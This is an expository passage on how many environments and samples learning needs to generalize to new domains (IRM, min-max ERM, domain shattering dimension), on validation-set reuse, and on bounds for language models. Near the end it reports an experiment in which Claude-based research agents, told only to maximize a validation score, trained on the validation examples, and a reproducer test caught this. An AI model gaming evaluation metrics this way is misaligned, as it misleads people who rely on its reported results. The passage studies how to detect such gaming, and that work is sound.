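On the first two versions, ERM's error barely fell as the sample grew, while IRM's fell by 44 and 21 percentage points. But IRM needed a lot of data. With 1,000 images it had no useful advantage on either version, and even with 60,000 it did only slightly better than a coin toss on the confounded digits. Under covariate shift, neither method was consistently ahead, which agrees with the theory.

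Two environments are far fewer than Proposition 5 requires. Arjovsky and colleagues' networks take images of 14 by 14 pixels in two color channels, which is 392 numbers, and even a linear model would need 784 environments. Two can be enough here because only the color's link to the label changes between environments. Kamath and colleagues study a simplified version of the task, with one yes-or-no signal for the digit and one for the color, and prove that any two different environments are enough to identify every invariant predictor in it.

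A regression experiment by Ahuja and colleagues had 10 features and again only two environments. In its anti-causal version, the squared distance between IRM's weights and the correct ones was 0.53 with 1,000 samples and 0.54 with 2,000, so more data no longer helped. ERM's distances were 0.75 and 0.77. Under covariate shift, where finding the correct weights does not depend on differences between the environments, both methods still improved with more data.

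### More spurious features than hospitals

Photographs and X-rays can contain many features that are linked to the label in one place but not in another. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies IRM in this situation, using a model that generalizes the example with brightness and marker size. For each label, some features have the same normal distribution in every environment. Another d_e features are also normally distributed, but their averages for each label vary between environments. The paper assumes unlimited data from every environment.

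For linear models, they prove that IRM chooses the best invariant predictor if and only if k > d_e. A weighted sum of the varying features has the same relationship to the label in every environment if its weights satisfy one linear equation per environment. With k equations and d_e unknown weights, a solution exists whenever k ≤ d_e and the averages are linearly independent. A model that adds this sum to the invariant features passes IRM's test and has a lower training risk than the invariant predictor, so IRM chooses it instead. Twenty hospitals are therefore enough for at most 19 such features.

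Rosenfeld and colleagues' second result is that IRM can fail for non-linear models even with more environments. They construct a model that ignores the varying features when these are near the values typical of a training environment, and otherwise uses them as ERM would. When there are many varying features, nearly all the training data lie in the regions where the model ignores them. With 1,000 varying features of variance 1, regions with a squared radius of 1,500 leave out less than about three in 100 trillion training examples. The penalty is therefore tiny, and no realistic sample could distinguish this model from the invariant one. But in an environment far from all the training ones, the model almost always uses the varying features as ERM would. If the spurious links are reversed strongly enough there, it is wrong at least about 97.5% of the time.

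The proof shows that such a model exists in a rich enough class, but not that training would find it. In a fixed list of 1,000 classifiers, the problem arises only if one of them behaves this way. Kamath and colleagues also note that the example depends on training environments that barely overlap, so a model can identify which environment an image came from.

### What the rescaling test misses

Kamath and colleagues' objection concerns the gradient version of IRM. Their example, described earlier, is a model that passes the rescaling test but does worse than ERM in a new environment. A short calculation shows why more environments do not help in this example.

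Code both signals and the label as 1 or −1, and consider models that predict a·x₁ + b·x₂. The first signal has a correlation ρ with the label in every environment, and the second has a correlation ρ_i that varies. Given the label, the signals are independent. The condition D_i = 0 then becomes

a² + b² − ρa + ρ_i b(2ρa − 1) = 0.

If the condition holds for two different values of ρ_i, then b(2ρa − 1) = 0 and a² + b² = ρa, so it holds for every value of ρ_i. Environments of this kind therefore give only two independent equations, however many environments there are. The solutions with b = 0 are the invariant model, a = ρ, and the model that always outputs 0. If ρ² > 1/2, two more solutions, with a = 1/(2ρ) and b² = 1/2 − 1/(4ρ²), use the unstable signal.

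A signal with ρ² above 1/2 is right more than about 85% of the time. In the colored digits, the stable signal is right only 75% of the time, so the spurious solutions do not exist and IRM can work. In Kamath and colleagues' example, the stable signal is right 90% of the time, and IRM picks a spurious solution unless the second signal's average accuracy over the training environments is between 29% and 71%. Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on colored digits with these settings, and IRM and ERM had about the same test loss. On the original task, IRM's test loss was clearly lower than ERM's.

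IRM's original definition avoids this problem. If there are finitely many possible inputs, and the probabilities depend on some parameter through an analytic function (one given by a power series), nearly any two environments are enough to identify every invariant predictor. This result also assumes unlimited data. If the two environments are almost the same, the engineers need very large samples to detect the differences.

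Even then, IRM can choose the wrong invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two invariant predictors. One has a risk of 0.47 in every environment, and the other has a risk of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second predictor, although the first has the lower worst-case risk when θ can also be positive.

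### Well-tuned ERM

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, each with several environments. They held out one environment at a time for testing, tried 20 settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

When the researchers chose the settings with validation images from the training environments, ERM had an average accuracy of 67.0% and IRM 66.0%. On the colored digits, ERM reached 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. IRM took a clear lead on this task only when the researchers chose the settings with images from the test environment, with 70.2% against 58.5%. This also put IRM slightly ahead on average across all seven datasets (69.2% against 68.9%), but ERM still had the higher average on the other six (70.7% against 69.0%). No method beat ERM's average accuracy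 by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing settings.

Choosing among 20 settings is a choice from a finite list of models. Validating on images from the training environments favors models that use the color, for the same reason that ERM does. But a hospital that wants its model to do well somewhere new has no images from there to validate on instead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method for new environments is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Ahuja and colleagues also chose IRM's penalty weight with validation images from the training environments, but they tried only four values, all of 10,000 or more. This may partly explain why IRM did so much better in their experiments.

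Ahuja and colleagues offer two explanations for the benchmark results, in a dialogue between two fictional students. The first is that people labeled most of these images by looking at them, so the link between image and label is nearly the same in every environment. This is close to covariate shift, where their theory predicts no advantage for IRM. The second is that IRM requires the environments to overlap once the model has extracted the right features. If photographs and sketches of birds produce completely different features, there are no shared features on which IRM can compare the environments.

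Both explanations are plausible, but the benchmark tested neither. If they are correct, IRM is less useful, because engineers would need to know how the labels arose and whether the environments overlap before choosing it.

### Matching whole distributions

Getting more than one equation from each environment can reduce the number of environments needed. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) does this by comparing the covariances of features, which measure how much the features vary and how they vary together. It keeps the earlier model with normally distributed features, but assumes that the covariances of the spurious features contain a random part that differs between environments.

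The method divides the training environments into small groups and uses a new group in each round to look for the largest set of combined features whose covariances, for a given label, are the same in every environment in the group. Stable features always meet this condition. A combination of spurious features may meet it in one group, by chance or by design, but is unlikely to meet it in the next. With high probability, each round removes at least half of the remaining spurious features.

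Ten rounds are therefore enough for about 1,000 spurious features. The total number of environments grows logarithmically with the number of spurious features, apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues also prove that, even with random covariances, if there are no more environments than spurious features, IRM can accept a model that uses only spurious features and ERM can do worse than chance.

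In a simulation with 3 stable and 32 spurious features, 1,000 samples per environment and 3 to 15 environments, the new method had the highest test accuracy. The theorem assumes unlimited samples, a linear relation between features and inputs, and a known number of stable features. The method also relies on a stronger kind of invariance than IRM does. For example, if one hospital sees more advanced cases of pneumonia, the genuine signs of disease have a different distribution there, and the method could discard them.

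In a second experiment, on digits with added noise, Chen and colleagues adapted an existing method that matches feature distributions while it trains the classifier. They could not use the full method because its first stage ignores the labels and would not find features that identify the digit. Matching at several layers of the network worked better than matching only at the last one.

### Comparisons in 2026

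Recent work has not found a method that is best overall. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls IRM "doubly underspecified" because it is trained on only some of the environments, with finitely many examples from each. Zhao likewise warns that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments do not vary the right factors.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) varied the diversity of the environments by changing the range of their spurious correlations. With 2,000 samples, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 54% at the lowest diversity to 76% at a high one, and IRM's rose even more. On colored digits, larger samples raised worst-group accuracy from 60% to 76% for ERM and from 62% to 84% for IRM. More varied environments therefore help both methods, and IRM's advantage appears mainly when data is plentiful.

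*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) measured how much accuracy IRM loses in text classification when the spurious link holds. The training texts contained a cue about actors that correlated with the label. On test texts where the cue matched the label, ERM was right 87.0% of the time and IRM 72.6%. On texts without the cue, ERM was right 75.9% of the time and IRM 71.6%. When the cue pointed to the wrong label, IRM did better, with 67.1% to ERM's 57.4%. If every new text contained the cue, IRM would have the higher average accuracy only if the cue were misleading in more than about 60% of them. An engineer who cares about the worst case would choose IRM here, since its lowest accuracy across the three kinds of test text was higher than ERM's.

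## 2011 to 2026: how many environments are needed to do well in a new one

IRM is meant to do well at a new hospital by finding features whose link to the disease is stable. Another approach assumes that the training hospitals and the new hospital are all random draws from the same larger population, and assumes nothing about features. The number of training hospitals, k, is then also a sample size.

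Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) sets out this model, in which we first draw k environments at random and then m examples from each. In 2011 Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott applied it to new environments that supply no labels. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) develops their example from blood testing. A machine measures individual cells in a patient's blood, and a pathologist marks the cells of one type by drawing boundaries on a series of plots. Each patient is an environment, because the measurements vary from person to person. A laboratory that has kept the marked plots of past patients would like software to mark the next patient's cells.

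### Low risk on average

Blanchard and colleagues aim for a low average risk over new environments. For a finite list of models, the basic formula already applies to this goal. If the engineers take one X-ray from each of 2,120 randomly drawn hospitals, the images are independent draws from one overall distribution, and ERM chooses a classifier whose average risk is within 0.1 of the best on the list.

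Taking more images from fewer hospitals is less effective, because images from the same hospital share its peculiarities. With m images from each of k hospitals, the variance of a classifier's empirical risk is

(V_between + V_within/m)/k,

where V_between is the variance of its risk from hospital to hospital and V_within is the average variance of the loss inside a hospital. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of patients at half of all hospitals and on 30% at the other half. Then V_between is 0.01 and V_within is 0.15. Even unlimited data from 20 hospitals give an estimate no more precise than 320 images from 320 different hospitals.

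Hoeffding's inequality treats each hospital's average loss as one observation between 0 and 1, so it requires 2,120 hospitals however many images each one supplies. With Bernstein's inequality, the required number can fall when each hospital supplies more images. If each hospital supplies 100 images and no classifier has a larger variance than the one in the example, 239 hospitals are enough.

The main theorem of Blanchard and colleagues has a similar structure. Their predictor uses all of a new patient's unlabeled cells to label each one, so it can adjust to that patient. One part of its error bound shrinks as the number of cells per patient grows, but another part, of order 1/√k for k patients, shrinks only with more patients. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) argues that existing bounds of this kind still do not cleanly separate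 the patient level from the cell level.

Again, the average risk can be low while the risk at some hospitals is very high. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to bound the fraction of such hospitals. If the average risk is 0.05, at most one hospital in six can have a risk of 0.3 or more.

### Low risk at nearly every hospital

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) sets a stricter goal. A classifier fails at a hospital if its risk there is above a limit τ. The engineers want a classifier that fails at no more than a small share γ of all hospitals, including those that supplied no data.

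Suppose for now that they know every classifier's exact risk at the k training hospitals, and that some classifier in H has a risk of at most τ at every hospital. The proof for a perfect model then carries over, with hospitals in place of images and failures in place of mistakes. A classifier that fails at more than a share γ of hospitals passes at k random ones with probability less than (1 − γ)^k, which is at most e^(−γk). By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that passes at all k training hospitals fails at no more than a share γ of new ones, provided that

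k ≥ (1/γ) ln(|H|/δ).

For 1,000 classifiers, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 99.03, so the engineers need 100 hospitals. Doubling the number of classifiers adds only six hospitals, and they would need 30 for a single classifier chosen in advance. Reducing γ to 0.01 raises the number for 1,000 classifiers to 991.

Few studies have data from that many hospitals. With 20 hospitals, the formula guarantees only that the chosen classifier fails at no more than half of new hospitals. With five, as in the WILDS collection of tumor images, it gives no guarantee.

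If no classifier stays within the limit at every hospital, the engineers can look for the one that fails at the smallest share of hospitals. The basic formula applies again, with each hospital counted as one example, and the engineers need 2,120 hospitals to come within 0.1 of the smallest possible share.

### Images inside each hospital

In practice the engineers have to estimate the risks, so they need a margin for error, α. Suppose some classifier h* has a risk of at most τ − α at every hospital. If τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, h* errs on at most 20% of patients at each hospital, and the engineers will accept an error rate of up to 30%. They choose the classifier whose largest empirical risk over the k hospitals is lowest, as in the direct remedy for known hospitals. Dwork and colleagues call this min-max ERM.

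If every estimate is within α/2 of the true risk, the largest empirical risk of h* is at most 0.25. The chosen classifier's is then no higher, so its true risk is at most 0.3 at all the training hospitals. Half of the failure probability goes to the draw of hospitals, which raises k to 106. The other half goes to the estimates. The union bound over k|H| pairs of a hospital and a classifier gives

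m ≥ (2/α²) ln(4k|H|/δ),

or 3,191 images per hospital and 338,246 in total.

This is more than necessary, because the estimates don't all have to be accurate. The engineers need h* to score at most 0.25 at every training hospital, which involves one classifier and k estimates. They also need each bad classifier to score above 0.25 at one or more hospitals. A bad classifier has a true risk above 0.3 at more than a tenth of all hospitals, and at any of these it is very unlikely to score 0.25 or less. Its chance of passing at a random hospital is therefore barely higher than with exact risks, and 106 hospitals are still enough to eliminate all the bad classifiers. The number of images falls to

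m ≥ (2/α²) ln(2k/δ),

which is 1,671 per hospital and 177,126 in total. The number of classifiers now affects how many hospitals the engineers need, but affects the number of images from each one only through k.

For infinite classes, *Rural Readiness* (2026) puts the total number of samples for min-max ERM at about k times the VC dimension, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on accuracy. It attributes this number to estimating every model's risk precisely in every training environment.

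As with known hospitals, ordinary ERM on the pooled images can select a classifier that has low average risk but fails at many hospitals, so it would not achieve the same goal.

### The domain shattering dimension

The bound of 100 hospitals depends on the number of classifiers but not on how much the hospitals differ. If all hospitals were identical, one would be enough. Dwork and colleagues therefore measure how many environments can be distinguished using the models in H.

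They say that H shatters a set of environments if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some model has a risk below τ − α throughout the first group and above τ throughout the second. The domain shattering dimension, D, is the size of the largest set that H shatters. With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, these four classifiers shatter two hospitals:

| Classifier | Risk at hospital A | Risk at hospital B |
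|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Removing any one of the four reduces D to 1. Shattering D hospitals takes at least 2^D models, so 1,000 models can shatter at most nine hospitals.

Dwork and colleagues prove that if some model has a risk slightly below τ − α in every environment, then with probability at least 1 − δ min-max ERM fails in a share of new environments of order at most

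(D ln²k + ln(1/δ))/k.

The number of environments needed is therefore about (D + ln(1/δ))/γ, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem does not state its constants, so it can't replace the figure of 100 hospitals. One of the logarithmic factors comes from models with risks between τ − α and τ, which count as neither passing nor failing. The usual Sauer–Shelah lemma does not cover such cases, so the proof uses a weaker version by Noga Alon and colleagues.

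Their lower bound has the same form without the factor ln²k, but it applies to a slightly different problem. In some families of environments, D is large even though the learner needs no training environments. For example, if no two hospitals see the same kind of image, a learner that knows the possible hospitals can work out in advance which model does best at all of them.

To rule this out, Dwork and colleagues add to the family an easy environment, in which every model is always right, and a partner for each shattered environment. The partner mixes the easy environment with a copy of the shattered one whose labels are reversed. No model can have a low risk in both a shattered environment and its partner. A coin toss decides which of the two exists, and the learner can find out only by seeing that environment.

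These environments are rare in the proof, so the learner needs at least D/(16γ) draws to see enough of them. For D = 9 and γ = 0.1, that is only six hospitals. The lower bound also applies only to learners that meet a stricter limit than τ. For τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, that limit is about 0.22.

### Similar hospitals and large classes

D can be far smaller than ln|H| when environments are similar. If every classifier's risks at any two hospitals differ by at most α, no classifier can have a risk below τ − α at one and above τ at the other, so D is at most 1 however many classifiers there are.

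More generally, suppose each hospital can be matched to one of a few reference hospitals so that every classifier's risks at the two are within α/2 of each other. Two hospitals matched to the same reference cannot both belong to a shattered set, so D is at most the number of references. If hospitals differ only in which of three scanners they use, D is at most 3, even for the earlier class of 2^838,860,800 possible network files. The formula with ln|H| would require about 5.8 billion hospitals for that class.

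D can also be at most 1 when hospitals have similar patient populations. Suppose the same image has the same diagnosis everywhere, and no kind of image is more than about 11% more common, or 10% less common, at any hospital than in some reference population. Then a classifier with a risk of at most 0.3 at one hospital has a risk at most 0.07 higher at any other. This increase is below α = 0.1, so D is at most 1.

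Without any assumption about similarity, D is at most of order d ln(1/α), where d is the VC dimension. To see why, suppose H shatters s environments. Then H contains 2^s models, any two of which differ in risk by more than α in at least one of the environments. A sample of order s/α² from each environment preserves all these differences, so the 2^s models must label the combined sample in 2^s different ways. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the number of labelings grows no faster than the sample size to the power d, which limits s to order d ln(1/α). Any class that is learnable in a single environment is therefore learnable in this sense.

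Some classes reach this limit. The class of single cut-offs on a score has a VC dimension of 1. But if the correct label alternates along the score, the risk rises and falls repeatedly as the cut-off moves, and the pattern can differ between environments. Dwork and colleagues use these patterns to shatter four environments with α = 0.01 and seven with α = 0.001.

They acknowledge that D is generally hard to compute because it depends on the models' true risks in unsampled environments. Engineers would have to justify a value for D from what they know about how hospitals differ.

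### Predicting more than one label

*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) lets the model return several labels when it is unsure, such as "pneumonia or healthy" in the X-ray example. The method keeps these sets small while requiring them to include the correct label at least 90% of the time, separately for each label and in nearly every environment.

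They also count passes and failures by environment, but without requiring a gap between the two. As a result, for linear classifiers with two or more inputs, they can construct arbitrarily large sets of environments that the class shatters, so no number of environments is enough for every distribution. The construction relies on tiny differences in recall. With ten environments, a classifier passes with a recall of 90% and fails with 89.998%. The gap α in Dwork and colleagues' definition excludes such cases.

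Tsibulsky and colleagues instead restrict the environments by assuming that the inputs for each label have a normal distribution whose covariance matrix is the same everywhere except for its scale. For V labels and q inputs, they need on the order of V²(q + ln(2V/δ))/γ² environments. They also need on the order of (q + ln(2kV/δ))/α² examples of each label from each environment, where α is now the allowance for estimation error. With two labels, ten inputs, γ = α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the unstated constants set to 1, that is about 5,800 environments and 2,300 examples of each label from each environment.

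The factor 1/γ² is probably larger than necessary, because the theorem covers only predictors that pass in every training environment. For those predictors, the argument for a perfect model gives 1/γ, apart from a logarithm.

Their experiments used far fewer environments. The table shows the share of new environments in which recall reached 90% for every label, first for ERM with one label per example and then for their method.

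| Data | Training environments | ERM | Set-valued method | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor images, by patient | 20 | 63% | 71% | 1.05 |
| Satellite images, by place and year | 20 | 8% | 72% | 1.10 |
| Wildlife photographs, by location | 80 | 71% | 82% | 1.01 |

Slightly larger sets thus helped a great deal on the satellite images, but 18% to 29% of new environments still missed the target. In the tumor data, a more cautious method met the target for 93% of new patients, but it usually gave both possible labels, with a median set size of 1.79 out of two.

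### Can more environments reduce the examples needed from each?

For the average risk, many hospitals with one image each are enough. Baxter found a different trade-off when each new environment can supply some labels of its own. The learner uses the training environments to choose a set of features, and each environment then fits its own classifier on those features. The number of examples per environment is of order

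a + b/k,

where a is the number needed if the right features were already known and b measures the complexity of the possible feature sets. Baxter (1995), in *Learning Internal Representations*, had already proved an early form of this law. If a = 100 and b = 10,000, one environment alone needs about 10,100 examples, while 100 environments need about 200 each. The floor a remains because every environment still has to fit a classifier.

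Once k is of order b, the features are also likely to suit a new environment, which then needs only about a examples. Baxter and Peter Bartlett learned a measure of distance from 400 Japanese characters, and it also worked for 2,600 new ones. The theorem's constants are again too large for planning a study. With 1,000 feature sets, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 307,000 environments.

*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) proposes a similar law for a single model that all environments share. With the paper's illustrative values and ε = 0.1, each environment needs 921/k + 50 examples, or 60 when k = 100. The law assumes a bounded loss, a finite VC dimension and a condition that limits how noisy the labels are. Each environment may have its own best classifier.

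However, the proof contains an error. Separate models fitted to each environment fit the training data at least as well as a shared model, but the proof has this inequality reversed. Suppose two hospitals see the same images and always record opposite diagnoses. Separate models can be right every time, while any shared model errs half the time on average. Zheng's bound on this excess error still falls to zero as the number of samples grows.

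The published sample size is also too small to bring the paper's own bound down to 0.1. With 60 examples from each of 100 environments, the bound is 0.14, and reaching 0.1 takes 91 examples from each. Zheng reports no experiments, so the proposed law is supported by neither a valid proof nor data.

### What random draws leave out

All the guarantees for new hospitals in this model require the training hospitals to be drawn independently at random from the population where the software will be used. Hospitals that volunteer data are rarely such a sample. Dwork and colleagues want to apply results from well-funded research hospitals in remote communities. But if only research hospitals supply training data, their theorem covers other research hospitals and gives no guarantee for clinics in remote communities.

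Independence can fail too. If 100 hospitals belong to ten chains, and the hospitals in each chain share equipment and procedures, they may provide little more information than ten independent draws. With 1,000 classifiers to choose from, ten draws guarantee only that the chosen one fails at no more than 99% of new hospitals. Changes over time cause a similar problem, because a scanner released next year is not in the population the engineers sampled.

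Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, point out that no guarantee can cover every new environment, because any fixed model does badly on some distribution. Their bound does not assume that environments are drawn at random, but it is useful only for environments close to a mixture of the training ones. It adds the distance from the new environment to the nearest such mixture, the largest distance between two training environments, and any difference in how the environments label the same input. Engineers cannot measure the distance to the nearest mixture or the difference in labeling without data from the new hospital.

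*Rural Readiness* considers environments that an adversary chooses. This matters even when environments are drawn at random, because a guarantee for 90% of hospitals still allows a classifier to fail at every rural clinic if those clinics make up less than a tenth of the population.

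## 2015 to 2026: reused validation sets, language models and research agents

Every guarantee so far, for one hospital or for many, requires the engineers to fix their candidates before they see the data they use to choose among them. But engineers usually test a model on a validation set, look at the score, change something and test again, often hundreds of times. Each new candidate then depends on the sample, so a union bound over only the candidates they tested no longer gives a valid guarantee.

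### How reuse defeats the union bound

Suppose the engineers have 2,120 X-rays and know nothing about pneumonia. They test 999 classifiers that answer at random and reverse the answers of those that don't score above 50%. All 999 now do slightly better than chance on these X-rays, with an average accuracy of 50.9%. The engineers then submit the majority vote of the 999 as their thousandth candidate. The vote combines 999 small advantages, so it is right about 71% of the time on the 2,120 images, but it is still right only half the time on new patients.

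For a fixed list of 1,000 models, 2,120 images are enough for every model's empirical risk to be within 0.05 of its true risk with 95% confidence. Here the gap is 0.21. The proof does not cover the thousandth candidate, because the engineers could not have listed it beforehand. It could have been any of 2^999 votes, one for each way the 999 tests might have turned out. A union bound over all these votes allows a gap of up to 0.41, which is consistent with the observed gap.

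### Counting the possible answers

The remedy is therefore to count every model the engineers might have built. Suppose each step they take depends only on their training data, their random seeds and the validation accuracies they have received. Their first model then does not depend on the validation sample. With 5,000 validation images, an exact accuracy can take 5,001 values, so there are at most 5,001 possible second models, 5,001² possible third models, and so on. The engineers follow only one path through this tree of possible models, but the whole tree is fixed before they draw the sample, so the union bound applies to every model in it.

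Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, credit the general theorem to Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and four co-authors, who published it in 2015. Suppose a model depends on the validation set only through one of |M| possible messages, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its empirical risk differs from its risk by at most

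√(ln(2|M|/δ)/(2n)).

This is the usual uniform convergence bound with |M| in place of |H|.

Exact scores allow an enormous number of messages. Also in 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard for machine learning competitions. It updates its published score only when a submission beats the best so far, and it rounds that score. Bertran and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the engineers learn after each query only whether the new model improved on the best so far.

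The first model always counts as an improvement. If the engineers make at most 50 queries, the model at the j-th improvement depends only on which of the 49 later queries produced the other j − 1 improvements. The number of ways to choose those j − 1 queries from 49 is 1 for the first improvement, 49 for the second and 13,983,816 for the seventh. Bertran and colleagues stop after seven improvements and divide δ = 0.05 equally among them. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin of error is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement, 3.1 at the second and 4.7 at the seventh.

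The same method of counting gives a margin for other kinds of feedback:

| Feedback after each of 50 queries | Margin for the chosen model (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None, with all 50 models fixed in advance | 2.8 |
| One bit, with at most 7 improvements | 4.7 |
| One bit, with any number of improvements | 6.1 |
| The exact score | 20.5 |

The number of improvements matters more than the number of queries. Raising the number of queries from 50 to 1,000, while still allowing at most seven improvements, increases the margin only from 4.7 to 6.4 points. The Ladder also makes the voting trick much harder. Among 999 random classifiers, fewer than eight would set a new record on average, so the engineers would learn almost nothing about the rest. However, the bound holds only if they fix the limits on queries and improvements before the first query.

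### How little a research agent needs to know

People have reused public test sets for years with less harm than the worst case suggests. Bertran and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models were less accurate on the new images, but those that did better on the old test sets mostly did better on the new ones too. Another 2019 study found little substantial overfitting in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle.

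One possible explanation is that successful methods are easy to describe. A researcher may look at thousands of scores and still settle on a short list of familiar choices, such as a network design, an optimizer and a learning rate. If a colleague could rebuild the model from a one-line note and any amount of background knowledge that doesn't come from the validation set, the model depends on the validation set only through that note.

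AI research agents make this easy to test, because researchers can restart an agent with no memory of earlier work. Bertran and colleagues used copies of the language model Claude Opus in three roles. An "explorer" edited a training program, trained a model and asked for its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds. A "compressor" read the explorer's logs and described the successful strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or word fragments). A "reproducer" received this description and the training data, but not the validation data or the explorer's code. Bertran and colleagues ran the experiment on eight datasets, with tasks including predicting income from census records, classifying photographs, modeling language and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

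The explorers improved the validation score at 41 checkpoints. At 38 of them (92.7%), the reproducer's model came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it, and the number was the same for 64-token and 32-token descriptions. The three failures were on the two image classification tasks. In one language modeling run, the strategy contained about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. A 16-token description was enough to reproduce its performance, but an 8-token description was not, because it left out details such as the batch size.

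The 5% criterion is lenient on some of these tasks. An explorer with 94% accuracy counts as reproduced if the reproducer reaches 89.5%, even though the error rate has then risen from 6% to 10.5%. Reproducers given an empty description averaged 79.2% accuracy on the census task and 91.1% on judging the tone of film reviews. The best models in the one-bit experiment, described below, reached 81.9% and 94.3%, within 5% of those results. The description clearly mattered on the synthetic gene data, where an empty one gave 61.8% and the best model reached 74.9%.

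The formal guarantee for the reproducer's model is also weak. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, counting every possible 32-token description gives a margin of 19 percentage points with 5,000 validation examples, and 6 points with 50,000. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, because it treats a random string of tokens as being as likely as a sensible recipe. The guarantee covers only the reproducer's model, so close agreement between the two models suggests, but doesn't prove, that the explorer's model is sound too.

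Their second experiment does give a guarantee for the explorer's own models. It replaced exact scores with yes-or-no answers from the one-bit Ladder. On all eight datasets, explorers given these answers did as well on held-out data as explorers that saw exact scores, or slightly better. They seem to have chosen mostly among strategies that differed enough for a yes or no to be sufficient.

For the five classification tasks, the researchers calculated 95% confidence intervals that hold for all checkpoints at once. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Chernoff's original bound, which is tighter for losses of 0 or 1 when a model is usually right. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 validation images and a final accuracy of 93.9%, this narrowed the interval from 4.7 percentage points on either side to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. Across all five tasks, the margins ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and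 the differences between validation and held-out accuracy from 0 to 1.9 points. When a late model's interval lies entirely above an early model's, engineers can be confident that the late model is better.

Similarity between models could also explain the lack of overfitting. Horia Mania and colleagues argued in 2019 that submitted models usually make similar predictions, which reduces the effective number of candidates, as near-copies of one network do. Reuse can still be harmful. Hu and Tang found a large bias with only 16 test items, whereas Bertran and colleagues' smallest validation sets in these experiments had 5,000 examples.

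### Agents that try to overfit

If a high score comes from peculiarities of the validation set, a reproducer without access to that set should fail to match the score. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples themselves and told them their only objective was to maximize the validation score. For several tasks, they also shrank the validation set (from 5,000 images to 200 for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels.

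The agents soon began training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data. Reproducers then worked from descriptions of up to 128 tokens. The researchers recorded a warning when the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. This test produced warnings at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%.

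This kind of overfitting was easy to detect because an agent that trains on the validation examples gains from data that the reproducer doesn't have, and reproducers were instructed to ignore any advice about using validation data. The experiment did not test agents that overfit through scores alone, and it could not detect an advantage below the 5% threshold. The 102 checkpoints came from only eight datasets, and successive checkpoints in one run are closely related, so the 100% figure is less certain than it would be with 102 independent checkpoints.

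A 128-token description can encode some overfitting. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it can hold about 2,000 bits. In the voting example, 999 bits are enough to list which random classifiers to reverse. A reproducer that had this list and could generate the same 999 classifiers would match the inflated score exactly.

Both experiments also depend on Claude not having memorized the validation data during its training. If it had, the explorer and the reproducer would share that advantage, and their agreement would mean little. Bertran and colleagues argue memorization is unlikely, because the explorers did not start with their best models and very short descriptions gave worse results. They suggest using data collected after Claude's training as a better check.

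### A neural network as one file among many

The agents' training programs adjust millions of weights to the training data, and nobody can list the resulting networks in advance. As before, they can count every possible file instead. A network with 7 billion weights of 4 bits each is one of 2^28,000,000,000 possible files, which makes ln|H| about 1.9 × 10^10. For a loss with a range of 1, keeping the gap between empirical risk and risk below 0.1 takes

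n ≥ ln|H|/(2 × 0.1²) ≈ 10^12

independent examples. Coming within 0.1 of the best possible network would take four times as many.

Language models train on trillions of tokens, but the tokens in a document depend on one another, so only whole documents can serve as independent examples. Finzi and colleagues point out that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. The naive count therefore gives no useful guarantee.

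The weighted union bound improves on this by using the size of the trained network's compressed file, as Wilson proposes. The engineers can train the network by any method, but they must choose the compression format before seeing the data.

To keep the gap below 0.1, the compressed file can contain only about 0.029 bits per independent example. A billion documents would allow a file of 3.6 megabytes, while the 7-billion-weight network is 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues compressed language models in this way to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for them, meaning bounds better than random guessing can guarantee. According to Finzi and colleagues, the models had to be compressed by a factor of more than 100, which badly damaged them.

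### Tokens that depend on one another

Counting tokens instead of documents makes n far larger, but the losses are then no longer independent. We can adapt Hoeffding's proof to handle this. For each token, take the expected loss given the text before it, and subtract the actual loss. This difference has an expected value of zero whatever the earlier text was, so Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expected exponential of the last difference given that text. We can take out that factor, move back one token and repeat, which gives the same product as for independent losses. This version is called Azuma's inequality, and Lotfi and colleagues used it in a second paper in 2024.

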